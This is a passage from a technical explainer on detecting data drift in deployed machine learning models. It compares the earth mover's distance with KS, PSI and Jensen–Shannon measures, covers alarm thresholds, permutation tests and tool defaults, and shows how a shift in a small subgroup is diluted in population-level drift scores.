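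The ratio becomes very strict in large samples. With 100,000 training rows and 20,000 rows in both the validation set and the new data, the expected baseline for a normal feature is 0.01 standard deviations, and a distance of only 0.014 standard deviations triggers an alarm. For the lender's ages, that is a change of about two months, which would hardly ever justify an investigation.

Alarm limits are more reliable when they are based on many baseline chunks instead of one. *Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action* (Müller, Abdelaal and Stjelja, 2024) describes how NannyML divides data into chunks by time, by number of rows or, by default, into ten parts. Its default alarm limits are three standard deviations either side of the mean in the reference data. If a year of ordinary weekly chunks gives distances with a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the upper limit is 0.06.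 These limits reflect a business's actual week-to-week fluctuations, including those from repeat customers, which the formula for independent rows leaves out. DataEval also has a chunked mode that compares each chunk with limits from the baseline data.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a distance as large as the observed one. For one column, it goes as follows:

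1. Compute the EMD between the reference and current samples.
2. Pool the rows and shuffle the labels "reference" and "current" among them, keeping both sample sizes the same.
3. Compute the EMD between the two shuffled samples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for instance 999.
5. Count the shuffles with a distance at least as large as the original one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1.

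The result is a p-value. If there is no drift, the labels are arbitrary and the original distance should be similar to the shuffled ones. A team that raises an alarm when the p-value is 0.05 or below will get false alarms in at most 5% of comparisons, whatever the shape of the column and however few rows it has. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, part of another monitoring tool's documentation, recommends two-sample tests in general for separating drift from natural randomness.

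For example, if the reference incomes are 20, 30 and 40 and the current incomes are 50, 60 and 70 (thousand a year), the EMD is 30. There are 20 ways to divide the six incomes into two labelled groups of three. Only the original division and the same division with the labels swapped have a distance of 30, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. Three rows per sample are too few for an alarm at the 0.05 level, even though the samples don't overlap.

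The shuffling is necessary because, as Ramdas and colleagues show, the distribution of the EMD without drift depends on F, which the team doesn't know, so no single table of critical values works for every column. They also construct a version of the distance that avoids this problem by replacing each reference value with the share of current rows at or below it. Without drift, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the test measures their distance from a uniform distribution, and the same critical values apply to all continuous features. However, the result depends only on the order of the values and no longer measures a change in units such as years or dollars.

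Computing time is rarely an obstacle, because shuffling changes only the labels and the pooled values need sorting only once. Dependent rows are a more serious problem. If customers have several rows each, shuffling individual rows breaks up their repeated values and makes the noise look smaller than it is. The labels should then be shuffled by customer instead of by row.

In very large samples, a permutation test detects changes too small to matter. With 100,000 rows in each sample, a rise of 0.02 standard deviations gives a p-value far below 0.001, although in the lender's age column that is a rise of only three months. A sensible alarm therefore requires both a small p-value, which limits false alarms from noise in small samples, and a distance above a threshold the team has chosen on practical grounds, which screens out trivial changes in large ones.

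### Defaults in current tools

Monitoring tools differ both in how they scale the distance and in when they raise an alarm.

| Tool | Measure for a numerical column | Default alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Evidently AI | EMD divided by the standard deviation, if the reference sample has more than 1,000 rows | 0.1 or more |
| DataEval (Wasserstein detector) | EMD divided by the EMD between training and validation data | Above 1.4 |
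| NannyML | EMD or another measure, for each chunk | Outside three standard deviations from the reference mean |
| Azure Machine Learning | Normalised Wasserstein distance, among other options | Above a threshold that the user sets |
| tab-right | EMD | None stated |

A threshold from one tool may be meaningless in another. A reading of 0.5 is a large shift in Evidently AI, while in DataEval it means the new data is closer to the training data than the validation set was. Müller and colleagues add that tools can implement a measure of the same name differently, so their results may disagree even when the settings look alike.

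### Many columns at once

False alarms become more likely as the number of columns grows. With 1,000 rows in each sample and a threshold of 0.1, a normally distributed column without drift has at least a 2.5% chance of a false alarm. For a table with 50 such columns, all independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is at least 72% per run. A team that gets a false alarm most weeks will probably start to ignore the alarms.

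DataEval reports drift for the whole table if any column exceeds its limit, so each added column raises the overall false alarm rate. Evidently AI by default requires half of the columns to drift, which almost eliminates false alarms for the whole table, since 25 of 50 independent columns would practically never cross the threshold together by chance.

If each column has a p-value, the team can correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of columns, so with 50 columns and a 5% level, each column needs a p-value of 0.001 or less. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or below, even if the columns are correlated. Reaching a p-value that low takes at least 999 shuffles per column. A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged columns. DataEval offers both corrections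 for one of its significance tests. Either correction makes real drift in a single column harder to detect.

Another option is to weight the columns by how much the model relies on them. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (Soukup, Plny and colleagues, 2025) averages the columns' drift scores, using the model's feature importances as weights that add up to 1. Suppose a lender's model has the scores and weights below.

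| Column | Normalised EMD | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| Age | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Years at address | 0.40 | 0.1 |

The plain average is 0.16 and the weighted average is 0.064, so only the plain average exceeds 0.1. Any average can hide a large change in one column. If one of 100 equally weighted columns moves by four standard deviations and the others don't change, the average is 0.04.

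Soukup and colleagues tried their method on a model that had to identify the service behind each connection in a year of encrypted internet traffic. They used a 5% threshold on a normalised Wasserstein distance. The paper doesn't define the normalisation, so 5% may not mean 0.05 standard deviations. The table gives the number of alarms over the year and the model's average F1 score, which combines the precision of its predictions with the share of cases it finds.

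| Set-up | Alarms | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, model never retrained | 191 | 0.546 |
| No weights, model never retrained | 335 | 0.546 |
| Weights, model retrained after alarms | 33 | 0.857 |
| No weights, model retrained after alarms | 28 | 0.856 |

Retraining clearly helped, but the experiment is weak evidence for weighting. The weights removed 144 alarms for the model that was never retrained, but that model performed badly for most of the year, so many of those alarms may have been justified. With retraining, weighting added five alarms and barely changed F1. The experiment also didn't compare retraining after alarms with retraining equally often on a fixed schedule, so it can't show how much the alarms contributed. F1 also sometimes fell without a matching rise in the drift score, as it did between May and July.

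### Choosing the window

The length of the current window determines both the noise and the delay. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications a day, has a very large reference sample, and runs the monitor daily on the most recent window. One day, a normally distributed feature rises by 0.2 standard deviations and stays there. Until applications received after the change fill the window, the true distance is 0.2 times their share of the window.

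| Window | Rows | Expected distance without drift | Days until the true distance reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 7 days | 700 | 0.05 | 4 |
| 30 days | 3,000 | 0.02 | 15 |

The one-day window is useless at a threshold of 0.1, because its average reading without drift is above that. The 30-day window has little noise, but it takes half a month to respond and can miss brief changes. If the feature rises by 0.5 standard deviations for two days, the true distance peaks at 0.14 in the seven-day window and at 0.03 in the 30-day window.

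Regular cycles can also raise the drift score. In the internet traffic data, the score rose every weekend, sometimes almost to the threshold, with no significant effect on the model's performance. A seven-day window always has the same mix of weekdays and weekends, so it avoids these rises if the reference sample also covers whole weeks. Seasonal businesses may need to compare December with the previous December.

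For very large datasets, Evidently AI suggests testing a sample of the rows, because some tests become too sensitive or too slow. Sampling makes sense for significance tests, but for the EMD with a fixed threshold it mainly adds noise. Reducing both samples from a million rows to 1,000 raises the expected EMD when there is no drift from 0.002 to 0.058. Computing the EMD for one feature takes little more than sorting, so keeping all the rows is usually better.

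A team that needs both speed and sensitivity can run two windows, each with its own threshold. In the example, a daily window with a threshold of 0.3 would catch sudden large errors, such as a change of units in an upstream system, and a 30-day window with a threshold of 0.1 would catch smaller, lasting changes.

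## How the distance behaves beside other drift measures

A change in a column can trigger an alarm under one drift measure but not another. The most common alternatives to the EMD are the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the Population Stability Index and the Jensen–Shannon distance.

### Three other measures

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves, while the EMD is the area between them:

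KS = maxₓ |F(x) − G(x)|

It ranges from 0 to 1. Monitors usually convert it to a p-value and raise an alarm if that is below 0.05.

The other two measures divide the feature into bins. Write pᵢ for the share of reference rows in bin i and qᵢ for the share of current rows. The Population Stability Index (PSI), a standard measure in banking, is

PSI = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The population stability index (PSI) has no upper limit. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means significant change, though *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper cut-off at 0.2. In *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, Ba (2026) points out that these cut-offs have no statistical basis, since the PSI that chance alone produces depends on the number of bins and rows.

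The Jensen–Shannon (JS) distance compares each sample with the average of the two. With mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2,

JS = √( ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ) )

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the samples have no bin in common. Some authors omit the square root and use the JS divergence, with natural logarithms. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, show that this version is about an eighth of the PSI when there is no drift, so a cut-off for one is far too high or too low for the other.

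If the shares of low, middle and high incomes go from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%, the KS statistic is 0.10, the PSI is 0.063 and the JS distance is 0.11. Reordering the three bins would leave the PSI and the JS distance unchanged, because both compare each bin only with the same bin in the other distribution. The EMD and the KS statistic depend on the order of the values, and only the EMD depends on how far apart they are.

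### Shifts in the mean and the spread

NannyML's *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods* compares the measures on simulated data. In the first two experiments, both samples had 1,000 rows and each setting had 500 trials. The reference values came from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the mean of the current data rose in steps from 0 to 7. The EMD grew in proportion to the shift, while KS and the JS distance rose quickly at first and then levelled off.

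The formulas give the same pattern. The table assumes a normal feature, very large samples and very fine bins.

| Rise in the mean (standard deviations) | Normalised EMD | KS | PSI | JS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.68 | 4 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.99 | 25 | 0.99 |

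The PSI grows with the square of the shift, so a PSI of 0.2 means a shift about 1.4 times as large as a PSI of 0.1 does, not twice as large.

NannyML also raised the standard deviation of the current data from 1 to 10 and kept the mean at 0. The EMD again grew in proportion to the change. KS is less suited to this kind of drift. If the two medians are equal, both cumulative curves pass through 0.5 at the same point, so the gap between them cannot exceed 0.5. The two measures can also put the same changes in a different order of size. Doubling the standard deviation of a normal feature gives a KS statistic of 0.16 and a normalised EMD of 0.80, while raising its mean by half a standard deviation gives a KS statistic of 0.20 and a normalised EMD of 0.50.

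### Features with two clusters

In several of NannyML's other experiments, the feature's distribution had two modes, or peaks. The table reproduces the main comparisons in simpler form. Half of the reference incomes are 20 thousand a year and half are 60 thousand, and each distinct income has its own bin.

| Current incomes, half of the rows each | EMD | KS | JS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 80 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
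| 30 and 80 | 15 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 60 and 80 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 30 and 70 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 120 and 160 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 220 and 260 | 200 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, only the upper cluster has moved. When the lower cluster also moves, from 20 to 30, the EMD rises from 10 to 15. KS stays at 0.5 because it measures only the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and the second shift adds a gap no larger than the first.

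The JS distance misses a different kind of change. It is the same whether the current values are 20 and 80 or 60 and 80, because half of the current rows share a value with the reference sample in both cases, even though the second change requires three times as much movement. NannyML considers such cases very rare in practice.

The EMD is 10 whether one cluster moves by 20, leaving the clusters at 20 and 80, or both move by 10, leaving them at 30 and 70. The JS distance differs between the two cases because the first change leaves half of the rows in place and the second moves them all. The difference may matter to a lender, since a model might still predict well when all incomes rise slightly but fail on a group whose incomes are far outside its training data.

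Once the samples no longer overlap, as in the last two rows, KS and the JS distance are at their maximum and only the EMD keeps growing. For most alarms this doesn't matter, because all three measures would already be far above any threshold. The difference is useful when a team wants to know how bad a fault is, or whether a repair has brought the values part of the way back.

### Extreme values and tails

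NannyML tested the effect of an outlier by moving a single data point further and further out. The EMD rose in proportion to the point's value, and the other measures did not change. In a sample of 1,000 rows, one row can change KS by at most 0.001, however extreme its value. NannyML advises against the EMD for features that may contain extreme outliers.

Heavy tails cause the same problem even when the data contains no errors. NannyML compared a normal reference sample with samples from Cauchy distributions, which look similar in the middle but produce very large values far more often. The EMD varied widely between trials, and more so as the Cauchy distribution got wider. This is expected because a Cauchy distribution has no finite mean, so its true EMD from a normal distribution is infinite. KS and the JS distance were much more stable.

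But KS is stable partly because it gives little weight to the tails, where both cumulative curves are close to 0 or 1. Linden (2026), in *Weighted k-Sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramér-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests*, simulated three groups, one of which differed from the other two. KS had the most power when the difference was near the centre. When the difference was in the tail, KS detected it hardly more often than its 5% false alarm rate, even with 4,000 total rows. The Anderson–Darling test, which gives more weight to the tails, detected it 62% of the time at that size. Linden did not test the EMD, but a simple example shows the contrast with KS. If 1% of rows move from two standard deviations above the mean to ten, KS is at most 0.01 and the normalised EMD rises to about 0.08. A lender worried about a few very large loan requests would want a measure that detects such a change.

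### Shifts of known size in real columns

Evidently AI's comparison used three columns, one with several modes, one with a long right tail and one with outliers. The tests that shifted every row included the 0.5% rise and rises of 1% to 20% of the column's mean. KS raised an alarm when its p-value fell below 0.05, and the PSI, the JS distance and the normalised EMD did so when they reached 0.1.

KS was by far the most sensitive in large samples, flagging a rise of only 0.5% once the samples exceeded about 100,000 rows. At 100,000 rows, the PSI and the JS distance detected drift only when the rise was above about 10%. The EMD was less sensitive than KS but more sensitive than the other two, and Evidently AI recommends it as a compromise.

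Much of this ranking comes from the thresholds. By the formulas for a normal feature, the normalised EMD reaches 0.1 when the mean rises by 0.1 standard deviations. The JS distance reaches 0.1 at a rise of 0.24 and the PSI at 0.32. A team could make the PSI about as sensitive as the EMD to this kind of shift by lowering its threshold to 0.01, if the samples were large enough to keep noise below that level. The KS alarm uses a p-value, so the rise needed to trigger it shrinks as the number of rows grows. It is about 0.015 standard deviations with 100,000 rows in each sample, and 0.1, the same as for the EMD, with about 2,300.

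The percentages don't apply to other columns. For the lender's ages, which have a mean of 41.5 and a standard deviation of 12, a 10% rise is 0.35 standard deviations. For outdoor temperatures with a mean of 5°C and a standard deviation of 10, it is 0.05 standard deviations, too small to trigger an alarm under either the PSI or the EMD.

Evidently AI also compared consecutive stretches of real data, with no artificial drift added. In one example, with 70,000 reference rows and 90,000 current ones, the PSI detected drift and the EMD did not. Evidently AI attributes this to the PSI's sensitivity to new values. Suppose a narrow income bin goes from 0.1% of rows to 5%, perhaps because a new form fills in a default income. That bin alone would add 0.19 to the PSI. If those rows moved by half a standard deviation on average, the normalised EMD would be only about 0.025, so the PSI is better for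 detecting this kind of fault.

### Independent comparisons

NannyML and Evidently AI both make monitoring tools, and the measure Evidently AI recommends for large datasets is also its default. Their results mostly follow from the measures' formulas, so commercial bias is a small concern. A larger concern is that simulated shifts may not resemble the drift that teams encounter.

Internet traffic data from Soukup and colleagues support part of the ranking. KS was more sensitive than the EMD above about 1,000 rows, where it often flagged more features, and KS gave more precise results on smaller samples. Soukup and colleagues therefore used KS for individual classes of traffic, which had fewer than 1,000 rows a day, and the normalised EMD for the whole dataset.

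*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured false alarms on a public census dataset. For 30 days, the daily batches came from the same distribution as the reference sample, so every alarm was false. The PSI, with ten bins and a threshold of 0.2, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 rows, on 29 days with 100 rows, and on fewer than two days with 200. KS raised alarms on an average of less than half a day at every batch size. The KS figures may be unreliable, because Singh reports that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it. Singh did not test the EMD.

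The PSI result looks like a contradiction of Evidently AI, which found that sample size had little effect on the PSI. But Evidently AI's smallest samples had 1,000 rows. From the large-sample theory that Ba sets out, the expected PSI without drift for B bins and samples of n and m rows is

expected PSI ≈ (B − 1) · (1/n + 1/m)

With ten bins and a very large reference sample, the expected PSI without drift is about 0.18 for 50 current rows and 0.045 for 200. For two samples of 1,000 rows, it is about 0.018, well below the threshold. Both findings are therefore expected, and the PSI is a poor choice for small batches unless the team adjusts the threshold.

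Even with suitable critical values, the PSI and the JS distance are weak at detecting a modest shift in small samples. Karasan and Hekimoğlu simulated a rise of 0.25 standard deviations in a normal feature. With 200 rows in each sample, tests based on the PSI and the JS divergence detected the shift 32% and 27% of the time. With 1,000 rows, both detected it about 97% of the time. An ordinary test of the difference in means would detect it about 70% of the time with 200 rows. Binned measures do worse here because they ignore the order of the bins, so they don't take into account that the rows all moved in the same direction.

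The broadest comparison, *Power Studies For Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Methods For Univariate Data* (Rolke, 2024), includes 100 two-sample cases. In most of them, the distributions differed only in their mean, variance, skewness (asymmetry) or kurtosis (tail weight). No test did well in every case. In most cases where the best test had a power of about 80%, some other test was below 30%. For continuous data, Rolke recommends a small set of tests that excludes KS and includes the EMD as one of three interchangeable options. This is moderate support for the EMD over KS as a test statistic, though power does not measure whether a detected change is large enough to matter.

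The alarm rule can matter as much as the measure. Müller and colleagues compared tools on sensor data from a building where carbon dioxide readings had changed after the ventilation system switched modes. Evidently AI's normalised EMD was 0.27, well above its threshold. NannyML's EMD crossed its limits in only 10% of the time periods, which they counted as a miss, while NannyML's JS distance crossed its limits in every period. The JS distance also did so for both columns of a second dataset, on energy use, but that dataset had no stable column, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have scored just as well.

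### Bins and categories

Using the PSI or the JS distance for a numerical feature requires choosing bins. Rows can move a long way without leaving their bin if the bins are too wide, and many bins will be nearly empty if they are too narrow. Karasan and Hekimoğlu suggest 10 to 20 bins for credit data, with at least five expected rows in each, and advise against equal-width bins for skewed features. With equal widths, a single extreme value can stretch the range so far that nearly all the other rows share one bin, and the measure misses almost any drift among them.

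The PSI is undefined if a bin is empty in one sample. Replacing the zero with a small number makes it computable, but the result depends heavily on the number chosen. If a bin goes from 5% of rows to none, it adds 0.31 to the PSI when the zero is replaced with 0.0001, and 0.06 when it is replaced with 0.01. The JS distance doesn't have this problem, because the average share mᵢ is above zero whenever either sample has rows in the bin.

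This also makes the JS distance a good choice for unordered categories. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) uses it as the default for categorical data because it rises sharply when a category is common in one sample and absent from the other. But with many categories, chance differences add up. NannyML compared samples of 7,000 rows with 200 equally common categories, then added extra rows to one category. Noise in the other categories largely masked the change in the JS distance. The largest change in any single category's share, which NannyML calls the L-infinity distance, showed the drift clearly. By the formula above, the expected PSI for these samples without drift is 0.057, which corresponds to a JS distance of about 0.10, already at Evidently AI's threshold. The EMD with a distance of 1 between every pair of categories has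 the same weakness, with an expected value of about 0.10 without drift.

### Which measure suits which feature

| Feature | Suitable measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical, without extreme values, such as age | Normalised EMD | Small samples inflate it |
| Numerical, with a long tail, such as income | JS distance, or the EMD after capping the values | Capping hides changes above the cap |
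| Numerical, with only a few hundred rows | KS test, or a permutation test on the EMD | KS is weak in the tails |
| Numerical, where new or default values are the main worry | PSI or JS distance | The result depends on the bins |
| Unordered, with few categories | JS distance | Rare categories add noise |
| Unordered, with many categories | Largest change in any one share | It misses small changes spread over many categories |

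A bank with years of PSI readings has good reason to keep using PSI, because they show what is normal for each column. For a new monitor on large samples, normalised EMD is a sensible default for most numerical features, because a team can set its threshold as a distance that is meaningful to the business.

None of these choices would help with the lender's income column. Its marginal distribution is the same in both samples, so KS, the PSI and the JS distance are all zero, like the EMD.

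## Why a shift in a small subgroup barely moves the population figure

In the lender's table, incomes in the two regions moved by equal amounts in opposite directions. A column's score can also stay low through dilution, where only one subgroup changes and it is a small share of the rows. When only one subgroup changes, the population EMD is exactly the subgroup's own EMD multiplied by its share of the rows.

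### The dilution identity

Suppose a subgroup makes up the same share π of the rows in both samples (from here on, π is a share and not the circle constant). Write A and B for the feature's cumulative distribution functions within the subgroup, before and after the change. Write R for the cumulative distribution function of all the other rows, which do not change. The share of all rows at or below a value x is a weighted average of the two groups:

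F(x) = π · A(x) + (1 − π) · R(x)

G(x) = π · B(x) + (1 − π) · R(x)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes R:

F(x) − G(x) = π · (A(x) − B(x))

The EMD is the area between the two cumulative curves, so

population EMD = π · subgroup EMD

For example, suppose ten applicants earn 20, 25, 30 and so on up to 65 thousand. In the current sample, the applicant who earned 20 earns 50, and the other nine earn the same as before. After sorting, the six lowest pairs each have a gap of 5 and the other four have no gap, so the EMD is 30/10 = 3, a tenth of the applicant's rise. Because the sorted pairing spreads that rise of 30 across six pairs, the plan no longer shows whose income changed.

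Wasserstein-2 doesn't follow this rule, because squaring the distances gives one long move more weight than several short moves with the same total length. In the example, Wasserstein-2 is 3.9. If every row in a subgroup moves by the same amount δ, Wasserstein-2 is between π|δ| and √π·|δ|, depending on where the other rows are. A shift in a 1% subgroup can therefore raise Wasserstein-2 by up to ten times as much as it raises the EMD.

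Researchers make the same assumption when they build test data. For example, *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) simulates subgroup drift by transforming the rows in one slice of the data and leaving the rest unchanged. Real changes are usually less simple, but similar rules cover two common variations. If the subgroup is new, and the reference sample has only the other rows, then F − G = π(R − B), and the EMD is the subgroup's share times its distance from the other rows. If several subgroups change but their shares stay the same, the population EMD is at most the average of their distances, weighted by share, and it can be much lower when the shifts offset one another.

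### The shift needed for an alarm

Dividing both sides of the identity by the column's standard deviation gives the same rule for the normalised EMD. To reach the usual threshold of 0.1, a subgroup's rows must move by 0.1/π standard deviations on average. The last column of the table assumes that incomes have a standard deviation of 20 thousand.

| Subgroup share | Shift needed (standard deviations) | Income shift needed (thousands a year) |
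|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 4 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 10 |
| 10% | 1 | 20 |
| 5% | 2 | 40 |
| 2% | 5 | 100 |
| 1% | 10 | 200 |

A 1% subgroup would rarely trigger an alarm unless something had gone badly wrong with the data, such as a change of units. The shift needed to trigger an alarm rises in proportion to the threshold. Bouabid and colleagues, working on climate models, treat a normalised EMD below 0.5 as a good match between two distributions. At that threshold, a 10% subgroup would have to move by five standard deviations.

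For some features, a small subgroup can't trigger an alarm however far its values shift. Incomes can't fall below zero, so a subgroup that earns 30 thousand on average can lose at most 30 thousand, or 1.5 standard deviations. If it makes up less than 6.7% of the rows, it could lose its entire income without triggering an alarm. A yes/no column that splits evenly has a standard deviation of 0.5. Changing every row in a subgroup from 0 to 1 therefore shifts the subgroup by only two standard deviations, so a subgroup with less than 5% of the rows can never reach the threshold.

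Dividing by the column's standard deviation makes the problem worse when a subgroup varies less than the population. Suppose students are 5% of applicants and their incomes have a standard deviation of 5 thousand, against 20 thousand for the whole column. If every student's income rises by 10 thousand, the shift is two standard deviations measured against other students, but only half of one measured against the whole column. Since only 5% of applicants moved, the population figure is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025.

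### A broker that starts reporting household income

Suppose 5% of a lender's applications come through one broker. The form asks for the applicant's own income, but the broker's new software fills in household income instead. The average income reported through this broker rises from 35 to 65 thousand, and incomes in all other applications stay the same. The income column's standard deviation is again 20 thousand.

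The broker's rows have moved by 30 thousand, or 1.5 standard deviations, which is 15 times the alarm threshold. But the population EMD is only 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 thousand, or 0.075 after normalisation, so the monitor raises no alarm. The EMD would be the same if every applicant had received a raise of 1.5 thousand, and an analyst would probably interpret it that way.

Sample size determines whether the change can be distinguished from noise. With 10,000 rows in each sample, the expected distance without drift is 0.018, so a permutation test would almost certainly give a very small p-value. But the distance would still be below the threshold of 0.1, so an alarm that requires both a small p-value and a distance above the threshold would not go off. With 1,000 rows in each sample, the expected distance without drift is 0.058, and the broker's error would be hard to tell from chance.

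The reading is even lower just after the change. If the broker switched software two days ago and the monitor uses a seven-day window, only two sevenths of the broker's rows have the new incomes, so the true distance is about 0.021.

Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would catch the broker once the window had filled, but it would also trigger an alarm whenever all incomes rose by 1 thousand, and 0.05 is below the average noise for samples of 1,000 rows. The lower threshold also wouldn't help much with smaller subgroups. If the broker supplied 1% of applications instead of 5%, the true distance would be 0.015, which is less than the average noise even with 10,000 rows in each sample.

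### Several columns at once

Comparing all the columns jointly doesn't remove dilution. The proof above uses cumulative curves, which work only for one feature, but the EMD has an equivalent definition for any number of features, called the dual form. *Orthogonal Representation Learning for Estimating Causal Quantities* (2025) writes it as a maximum over functions:

EMD(P, Q) = max |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]|

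Here P and Q are the distributions behind the two samples, and E_P[f] is the average of f over P. The function f gives each row a score, and its slope is at most 1, so the scores of two rows can't differ by more than the distance between the rows. The EMD is the largest gap in average score between P and Q that any such function produces.

For any f, the average over all rows is π times the subgroup's average plus (1 − π) times the average of the other rows. The other rows' average is the same before and after the change, so it cancels when one overall average is subtracted from the other, and the gap over all rows is π times the gap within the subgroup. Since this is true of every f, the largest gap over all rows is also π times the largest gap within the subgroup. The identity therefore holds for any number of columns.

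The same argument applies to the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a popular measure for joint comparisons. MMD is also the largest gap in average score, but over a different set of functions, which depends on a formula for how similar two rows are (the kernel). The proof works for any set of functions, so MMD also falls in proportion to π. Many implementations report squared MMD, which falls with π², so a 5% subgroup contributes only 1/400 of its own squared MMD. Singh and colleagues contrast MMD with their own measure, which can be large when only a small subgroup differs.

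The EMD has an advantage over kernel distances when some values are very distant. *Kernel Trace Distance* (2025) proves that mixing a share ε of other data into a distribution changes its kernel distance from any third distribution by at most 2ε, and that the proof also works for a version of MMD. A 1% subgroup can therefore change such a distance by at most 0.02, however far it moves. The EMD has no such limit, so a 1% subgroup can trigger an alarm if it moves far enough.

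### Dilution in the other one-column measures

At every value, the gap between F and G is π times the gap between A and B. The KS statistic is the largest gap between F and G, so for a given subgroup shift it is proportional to the subgroup's share, and a shift in a 5% subgroup can never raise it above 0.05. The EMD on unordered categories that are all equally far apart is also proportional to the subgroup's share, as is the largest change in any one category's share.

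The PSI usually falls faster. Write aᵢ and bᵢ for the shares of the subgroup in bin i before and after the change, so that qᵢ − pᵢ = π(bᵢ − aᵢ). For small changes, the expansion that Ba uses gives

PSI ≈ Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ = π² · Σᵢ (bᵢ − aᵢ)²/pᵢ

Halving the subgroup's share, π, cuts the PSI to about a quarter. The JS distance is the square root of a divergence that, for small changes, is roughly a constant fraction of the PSI, so the distance falls in proportion to π.

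The next table shows the population readings when a subgroup's values rise by one standard deviation. The figures are for very large samples, a normally distributed feature, a subgroup that starts with the same distribution as everyone else, and ten bins that each hold a tenth of the reference rows.

| Subgroup share | Normalised EMD | KS | PSI | JS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
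| 20% | 0.20 | 0.077 | 0.040 | 0.084 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.038 | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.0027 | 0.022 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

When everyone shifts, the PSI and the EMD are almost equal. When 5% of the population shifts, the EMD is about 18 times as large as the PSI.

If the subgroup starts with the same income distribution as everyone else, the PSI with these bins is highest when the whole subgroup ends up in a single bin. Even then, it reaches 0.1 only if the subgroup makes up at least about 12.5% of the rows, however high its incomes rise.

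The exception is a subgroup that moves into a nearly empty bin, like the applicants with the default income from a new form. The approximation fails because pᵢ is tiny in that bin, and the PSI can be large even for a small subgroup. When a small subgroup moves to values that are already common, the PSI is much less sensitive than the EMD.

### An experiment with a fifth of the rows

Evidently AI tested dilution in its comparison of drift measures. In samples of 100,000 rows from three real columns, it raised only 20% of the current values, by 5%, 10%, 30%, 70% or 100% of the column's mean, to imitate a change in one segment, such as a region.

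| Measure | Rise detected when all rows move | Rise detected when 20% of rows move |
|---|---|---|
| KS p-value | From 1% | From 5% |
| PSI | Above about 10% | Only very large rises, such as 100% |
| JS distance | Above about 10% | Barely, even for large rises |

The PSI results agree with the formulas. For a normal feature with ten bins, the PSI reaches 0.1 when all rows rise by 0.32 standard deviations, or when a fifth of them rise by 1.6, five times as far. In Evidently AI's test, the PSI alarm began between rises of 10% and 20% of the mean when all rows shifted. The PSI began to react to the segment at about five times that, or 50% to 100% of the mean.

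KS remained sensitive because, with 100,000 rows in each sample, a gap of about 0.006 between the cumulative curves is enough for a p-value of 0.05. If the values in a fifth of the rows rise by only 0.08 standard deviations, they produce that gap. The smallest rise in the segment test was 5%, and KS might well have detected smaller ones.

By the dilution identity, the normalised EMD reaches 0.1 when the segment rises by 0.5 standard deviations, which puts the EMD between KS and the PSI. That rise is about 14% of the mean for the lender's ages and 50% for a column whose standard deviation equals its mean.

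The experiment shifts every value in the segment by the same amount, which is more uniform than most real drift, but its main finding doesn't depend on that. Evidently AI concludes that drift gets harder to detect as the segment gets smaller, whichever test a team uses, and recommends monitoring important segments separately.

### Pooled and separate readings in practice

*REDNET-ML* (Alhashemi, 2026) describes a model that uses satellite data to estimate the risk of harmful algal blooms off Oman near coastal plants, such as desalination plants. Alhashemi compared the model's risk scores for 2025 with those for 2017 to 2024. At individual plants, the KS statistic ranged from 0.44 to 0.67. The PSI ranged from 1.4 to 5.2 at individual plants but was much lower, about 0.79, when the plants were pooled.

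The pooled figure is lower than any single plant's, which Alhashemi attributes to smoothing across plants. Because the scores shifted at every plant, dilution alone doesn't explain the gap. The plants' scores probably differ, so one plant's new scores fall in a range where another's old scores were already common. Empty bins may also have inflated the single-plant figures, since each plant has fewer scores than the pool. The pooled PSI was still far above the usual cut-offs, so a monitor would have raised an alarm but greatly understated the change. The comparison uses the model's output rather than an input column.

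Pooling hides less of a shift when most subgroups shift together. *Severe but Harmless* (2026), a study of traffic forecasting, computes the EMD separately for each road sensor and averages the results. As a check, it also computes the EMD with all sensors pooled, and the weekend shift in one dataset still has the smallest distance, at 49.7 against 68.3 and 140.8 for the other settings. Weekends presumably change traffic at most sensors, so few unchanged readings dilute the shift.

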